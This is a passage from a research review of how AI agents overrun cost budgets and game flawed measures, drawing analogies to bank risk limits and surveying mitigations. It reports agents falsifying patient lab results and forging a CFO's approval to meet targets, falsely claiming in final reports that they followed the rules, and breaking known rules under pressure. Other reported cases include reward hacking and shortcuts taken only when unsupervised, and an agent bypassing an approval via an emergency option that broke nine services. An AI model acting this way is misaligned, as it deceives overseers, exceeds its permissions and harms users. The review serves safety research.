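Overspending has the most evidence, including cases from real use. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which language-model agents spent more than their operators intended. An agent might keep retrying a failed call for a few cents each time until it has spent thousands of dollars. The incidents come from public bug reports, so they show that the problem recurs across many software frameworks but not how common it is.

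Some of these overruns happened because the software had no cap, and others because it enforced the cap badly. When one agent delegates work to several others, they may all spend the same remaining balance. In Khan's test of this error, the faulty program overspent in all 30 runs, while three corrected versions never did. *GateTruth* (2026), a study of chip-design benchmarks, reports that its software checks the budget only between an agent's calls, so one long call can exceed the limit.

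Agents are also poor at judging what a task will cost. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading agents to predict their remaining spending as they worked. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks they were unlikely to finish. More capable agents were only slightly better at these predictions.

A rule that forbids an action works like a budget of zero. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents break such rules to finish a job. Each of its 97 office scenarios gave an agent a task it could complete only by breaking a rule, such as paying an invoice that lacked a required signature. Twelve openly available models each worked through the scenarios with and without pressure to persist. The pressure was instructions to keep going until the work was done, plus up to six automatic reminders when the agent stopped early.

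| Where the agent learned of the rule | Violations without pressure | Violations with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had usually seen the rules they broke. Under pressure, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In a sample that another model reviewed, the agent had usually written the rule down first, and its most common reason for breaking it was the user's goal. Half of the violations that occurred only under pressure came before any reminder, so the opening instructions were enough to cause them.

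Under pressure, the violation rate for document rules ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% across models. Agents couldn't finish these tasks honestly, so the rates are much higher than one would expect in ordinary work. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, report the same tendency when agents can't both comply and reach their goal. They find that stronger reasoning speeds it up because models construct justifications for the violation.

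### Staying within budget through a flaw in the measure

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small example of this failure. A simulated robot moves around a 5-by-5 grid with four patches of dirt, which it can carry to a bin or cover with a rug. The true objective is to put the dirt in the bin, but the robot's reward depends on a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty.

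Osei first trained the robot on the sensor alone. A second version added a cost of 1 for each patch the robot covered and another 1 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Training subtracted twice the total cost from the reward.

| | Sensor only | Sensor and cost term |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Patches delivered to the bin | 0 | 2 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |

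The sensor reading is the same in both columns, so a developer who looked only at the sensor could not tell the robots apart.

The cost term works because it covers every way to fool this sensor. A patch that no longer looks dirty is in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's hands, so the improvement in the sensor reading equals the number of patches delivered to the bin plus the cost. If a hard cap kept the cost at 1 or less, a robot that cleared all four patches would have to deliver at least three to the bin. Osei proves this but tests only the fixed penalty.

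The fix required the designer to know both tricks in advance. If the robot could also push dirt off the grid, it could raise the sensor reading without penalty. The robot also needed 20 demonstration episodes of genuine cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot moved back toward its old behavior. The demonstrations may therefore explain much of the improvement, but the study does not test the cost term without them.

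Osei trained and tested the robot on a single layout, and even there the fix was incomplete. Osei writes that the robot no longer abandoned dirt, but also reports a remaining cost of 1. Since this robot covered nothing, it must have ended the episode still carrying a patch.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found similar behavior in language models. They converted nine small grid games into text and recorded the agent's reward and its true performance, which the agent could not see. In Boat Race, one of the games, an agent is supposed to complete laps but earns points for crossing arrows. After training, models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters stepped back and forth over one arrow. They earned about 22 points, but their true performance was near zero, compared with about 50 for completing laps.

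The models may not have known what they were supposed to do, because the prompts left out the goal. When one larger, untrained model was told to complete laps, its true performance rose from −9 to 22. Another model reached 48 without that instruction. Missing instructions therefore explain part of the failure. The flaw in Boat Race is also in the reward, and no cost budget would have corrected it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the more general point that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still game its reward.

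The safety-hacking experiments by Wachi and colleagues are closer to how companies use language models. In these experiments, a system returns the highest-scoring answer that passes a learned safety filter. The researchers generated 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts and used a second classifier to decide whether the chosen answer was really unsafe.

Of the answers that passed the filter, 9.1% were unsafe with a single candidate and 13.4% with 256 candidates. When the researchers used a different reward model to rank the same answers, the rate fell to 6.8%. The filter made the same errors with both reward models, but only the first tended to rank the unsafe answers that passed the filter highly. This matches the earlier arithmetic, in which under-measurement does the most damage when harmful actions also earn more reward.

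Proofs and controlled experiments provide evidence for this second kind of failure, but most of the experiments are small games. Unlike overspending, this failure leaves no large bill or other obvious sign, so a lack of reports from real use is weak evidence that it is rare.

### Altering the measure

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on tasks with a performance target and rules that made it hard to reach. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial. The database contained 55 patients, but 25 had a lab result of 10.5, just above the cutoff of 10.0. The agent called these results data entry errors, with no evidence, and overwrote all 25, so the eligibility script applied the correct rule to false data.

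Across 40 scenarios, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and most models had a rate of at least 25%. These rates include both agents that falsified records and agents that exploited a weak check, for instance by creating an empty file where a script only tested that a file existed. The benchmark therefore does not show how often agents alter a measure rather than exploit its flaws.

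Softer wording reduced violations only slightly. Each scenario had one version that ordered the agent to reach the target and another that only described the target as important. Among pairs in which both runs finished, the models committed violations in about 34% of runs with the order and 29% of runs without it. The setting mattered far more. When agents checked statistics for a journal submission, 66.7% of runs involved violations, compared with 4.5% when they did nearly the same work for a grant renewal.

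Seven of the 11 models with violations rated at least 82% of their own bad runs as unethical when they reviewed them separately afterward. This differs from UBS, whose supervisor found no evidence that staff knew the danger and ignored it. But a model that rates an action as unethical on review may not have considered the ethics when it acted.

Lee and colleagues also saw agents tamper with records. One agent added a note falsely stating that a chief financial officer had approved a regulatory filing by email, then submitted the filing. In 60 of a sample of 178 violations that occurred only under pressure, the agent falsely claimed in its final report that it had followed the rules. A cost measure based on agents' own reports would have missed at least a third of these violations.

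In the game Tomato Watering, an agent can use a bucket to make every tomato appear watered. Çağatan and Zhao found that GPT-5-mini received an average reward of 13.3, while its true performance was 3.4. The prompts did not explain the game, so it is unclear whether the model understood the trick.

These results show that current models will alter a measure when they have access to it and a reason to change it. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers designed the scenarios to make cheating possible and useful.

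### Whether more capable agents exploit measures more

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave agents flawed rewards in four simulated environments and varied the agents' capability, for example by using larger neural networks. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while their true performance fell, sometimes abruptly. In one traffic simulation, agents were rewarded for high average speed, although the goal was short journeys. Agents with small neural networks let cars merge onto the highway, while those with larger ones blocked cars at the entrance to keep highway traffic fast.

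Later results are less uniform. Li and colleagues compared newer and older models from nine product families and found that the newer model committed more violations in four and fewer in five. Only the increases for Grok, from 40.0% to 62.8%, and GPT, from 6.3% to 21.2%, were clearly larger than chance would explain. Developers change both safety training and capability between versions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of capability.

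Çağatan and Zhao made a cleaner comparison by training models of different sizes in the same way. In their game, Absent Supervisor, the agent's reward includes the penalty for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while its true performance always includes it. After training, two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model had a reward of about 25 and a true performance of about 10. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were about 40 and 25. The larger model did better on both measures, but its reward still exceeded its true performance by about 15 points. On this evidence, greater capability can reduce the total harm without narrowing the gap between reward and true performance.

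### The four bank routes and what an agent would need

**Tail losses.** A trader can sell insurance against rare disasters and stay under a VaR limit. An agent can do the equivalent by taking actions that earn steady reward but occasionally have a very high cost. An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't need to know whether the budget caps an average or a quantile, because training reinforces whatever earns more reward within the cap. An agent that plans without this training would need to know how the developer calculates the limit and roughly how likely the disaster is. The benchmarks above don't test for this, so the best evidence is still the work on tail risk in simulated robots.

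**Unscored actions.** This route requires the least, because the action only has to be available and the agent has to come across it during training. Osei's robot learned to use the rug without any hint, much as UBS's desks settled on super seniors because these had almost no measured risk. If the cost function assigns an action no cost, even an enormous penalty has no effect, as in Shmueli and Shperberg's one-step problem.

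**Timing.** Lehman could time its actions because it knew when its quarters ended. An agent likewise needs some sign of when its actions count, and in the Absent Supervisor environment the screen shows whether the supervisor is present. Before any training, all four models that Çağatan and Zhao tested took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they were ignoring the penalty rather than timing the shortcut to avoid it.

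The trained 14-billion-parameter model seems to have done something closer to window dressing. In the original 2017 version of this game, the supervisor is present in half of the episodes and the penalty is 30 points, so an agent that always takes the shortcut loses an average of 15 points of reward. This model's reward of about 40 was close to the maximum, so it must have avoided the shortcut in nearly all supervised episodes. Its true performance was 15 points lower, as expected if it took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent. This is an inference from averages, and the researchers stopped these runs early because they were expensive.

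An agent can also avoid further costs by ending the episode. In another of the games, the agent loses a point for each step, and falling into water ends the episode. Several of the trained models learned to head for the water, because failing quickly lost fewer points than a long, unsuccessful search for the goal.

**Model change.** JPMorgan replaced the model that measured its risk. To do the same, an agent needs to be able to edit the cost function or the records it reads, or to influence the people who maintain it. A standard constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) allows neither, but many office agents can edit files, as the clinical trial case shows. Developers can also loosen the budget themselves, as JPMorgan did with its $95 million limit, if they retrain a cost model so that it gives lower scores and leave the threshold unchanged.

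### Where the comparison with banks fails

Rare losses should be less of a problem for an AI agent than for a bank if the agent's cost function scores them correctly, because the agent can see them often enough in training to learn to avoid them. A bank gets about 250 trading days a year, so most banks would go many years without seeing a disaster that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each day. Training can involve millions of trials, and an agent that trains for a million episodes with the same chance in each would see the disaster about 100 times.

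Running so many trials also makes flaws in the measure more dangerous. If an agent exploring at random finds an under-measured action in only one episode in 100,000, it will still find that action about ten times in a million episodes, and training can then reinforce it. A trader would need some insight or luck to find such a flaw.

A language-model agent at work is more like a bank employee because it handles each task once or a few times, reads the rules and gives reasons for breaking them. But it has no bonus or career at stake, and when it broke rules in Lee and colleagues' scenarios, it was mostly to finish someone else's task.

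Unlike bank supervisors, developers can also run the same agent again with a better cost measure or a tighter budget. Under-reporting was worst at banks short of capital, so the gap between an agent's true and measured cost may widen as its budget tightens. Developers could test this by running the agent under several budgets. The experiments above compare agents with and without a cost term or pressure, but they don't vary the size of a budget.

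### Pessimistic cost estimates

A developer can estimate costs on the high side. One of the training methods described earlier does this with an upper confidence bound, and Khan applies the same idea to spending. Before each call, the software reserves a high estimate of the cost and blocks the call if the remaining budget can't cover it. After the call, it returns any unused amount to the budget. In live tests with several models and settings, the agents never exceeded their budgets.

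The simplest version reserved four to six times the actual cost. Suppose that each call costs $1, the software reserves $5 and the budget is $10. After six calls, the remaining $4 is too little for another reservation, so the agent loses four of the ten calls its budget would cover, or 40% of its reward if every call is equally useful. More accurate estimates nearly eliminated the excess but added one to two seconds to each call.

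Caution can reduce reward in reinforcement learning too. On EcoAnt, Canary's conservative cap yielded less than half the reward of the method that counted violations directly.

A safety factor can't correct a cost of zero, because five times zero is still zero. Khan's method may also reserve too little for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on output length does not cover.

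### Thresholds drawn from the remaining budget

An average budget allows short bursts of dangerous behavior. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, converts the budget into a limit on each action:

limit at step t = remaining budget ÷ remaining steps

If a proposed action's cost would exceed this limit, the software replaces it with a safer one. The limit also tightens in dense or rapidly changing traffic. As long as an action within the limit is always available, the measured cost stays within budget in every episode, not just on average.

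In four driving simulations, this reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069 without retraining the agent. The gain was much smaller in one of the hardest settings, where cars merged in the most changeable traffic and the rate fell only from 0.0254 to 0.0198.

The method scores danger by how close the car comes to other vehicles. This score fell sharply, but in most tests the smallest distance to another vehicle fell too. Tomashevskiy interprets this as a sign that the software steps in only when needed. Fewer collisions support that view, but a developer should still check why the score improved when the smallest distance shrank.

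The formula can also push all the harm to the end of an episode when each step costs either 0 or 1. Suppose a robot has a budget of 25 speeding steps in an episode of 1,000, and each speeding step costs 1. The limit starts at 25 ÷ 1,000 = 0.025, so the software blocks all speeding. After 975 steps without speeding, the limit is 25 ÷ 25 = 1, and the robot may speed for all of the last 25 steps.

Tomashevskiy gives an upper bound on the lost reward but did not measure it. If the software replaces at most 5% of actions, each replacement lowers the reward by at most 1 point, and the discount factor is 0.99, the total loss is at most 0.05 × 1 ÷ 0.01 = 5 points. For comparison, an agent that earned 1 point at every step would have a discounted total of 100.

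### Budget-conditioned reachability

An action with a low immediate cost can make high costs unavoidable later. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, therefore estimate the lowest total cost the agent could still achieve after each action, and allow the action only if this estimate is within the remaining budget. The agent then maximizes reward among the allowed actions, without a penalty that has to be adjusted during training.

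When outcomes are random, the method raises the budget after a bad outcome. Suppose the agent has 10 left and considers an action with no immediate cost. There is a 90% chance that it will face no further cost, and a 10% chance that even the lowest-cost policy will cost another 50. The expected cost is 5, so the method allows the action and has 5 to spare. Ignoring discounting, the new budget is 5 if all goes well and 55 if it doesn't. These average 10, so the original budget holds in expectation, but the method does not protect against rare, very high costs.

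Brahmanage and Kumar trained their agent on recorded data from 38 simulated tasks. The table compares the agent's average rewards with those of rival methods. Average costs are in brackets, where 1 is the budget.

| Tasks | Rival with the highest reward | Best rival within budget | Reachability method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym (21 robot tasks) | 0.54 (1.06) | 0.36 (0.76) | 0.38 (0.57) |
| BulletGym (8 robot tasks) | 0.68 (1.04) | 0.57 (0.86) | 0.58 (0.67) |
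| MetaDrive (9 driving tasks) | 0.74 (1.24) | 0.42 (0.80) | 0.69 (0.81) |

The method earned 7% to 30% less reward than the highest-reward competing methods, all of which went over budget. Compared with the best competing method that stayed within budget, it earned slightly more on the robot tasks and much more on the driving tasks. All these costs are measured costs, so if the data give a dangerous action a low cost, the method will treat it as safe.

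### Crude caps on total activity

A cap on activity limits the damage from undetected errors. In the system that Wachi and colleagues studied, the simplest cap is a limit on the number of candidate answers. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and have a higher reward score than any safe answer. The system then returns an unsafe answer 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 99% with 500.

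The researchers tested a subtler cap, which limits how strongly the system can favor high-scoring answers over other answers that pass the filter. If a share κ of the accepted answers is unsafe, the chance of returning an unsafe one is at most

κ + √((C − 1) κ (1 − κ))

where C is 1 for a random choice among accepted answers and rises as the system concentrates on fewer of them. With κ = 1% and C = 2, the chance is at most about 11%, however many candidates the system generates. The cap can't bring the risk below κ reliably, because it does not correct the filter.

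The cap's effect on safety depends on the reward model. With the reward model that favored unsafe answers, the cap kept the rate of unsafe answers closer to that of a random choice. With the other, the capped system returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% without the cap. The cap also lowered the reward score, but this doesn't necessarily mean the answers were worse. With the first reward model, a separate judge of safety and usefulness gave the uncapped system lower ratings as the number of candidates grew.

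### A default charge for unfamiliar actions

Bank regulators set a separate capital charge for risks with too few real price observations. A developer could similarly assign a high default cost to any action that is rare in the cost model's data. In the earlier worked example, activity B's low measured cost let the agent do 50 units on a budget of 10. If B were rare in the data and had a default cost of 1 per unit, the agent could do only 10 units.

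This safeguard still needs a direct test. The nearest evidence comes from Brahmanage and Kumar, whose agent learns only from actions in its data. This restriction is similar to an infinite penalty on all other actions, but their results don't isolate its effect.

A default charge also discourages safe new activities. If a new activity has a true cost of 0.5 per unit and a default charge of 1, an agent with a budget of 10 can do 10 units instead of 20 and loses half its reward. The developer could lower the charge as it collects data on the activity. But the agent would then have a reason to make dangerous actions resemble familiar ones, just as banks have a reason to find extra prices for rarely traded risks.

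### A cost measure the agent cannot edit

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes agents that exploit a flawed reward from those that exploit gaps in their environment, and says the two usually need different fixes. Write access to the measure is a gap in the environment. In the clinical trial scenario, read-only patient records would have stopped the falsification without changing the agent's reward or training.

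Khan's budget counter is built this way. A program that tries to copy the budget or spend it twice will not compile. With only one agent, an ordinary four-line counter prevented overspending just as well, so the extra protection matters mainly when agents delegate to one another. It has little effect on reward, apart from the reservations described above. But Khan's counter relies on the provider's usage figures, so it is only as accurate as those figures.

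Lee and colleagues kept their scoring code and the logs it used away from the agents' computers, so they could still detect a violation even if a forged approval got a filing accepted. This protection makes harm visible but does not prevent it. In one run, a user told an agent not to revoke a security certificate without a manager's approval. The agent tried to approve the request itself, but the software refused. The agent then revoked the certificate through an emergency option, which caused all nine services that used the certificate to fail. Removing that option would have prevented the failure, but it would also have left staff with no quick way to revoke a certificate in a real emergency.
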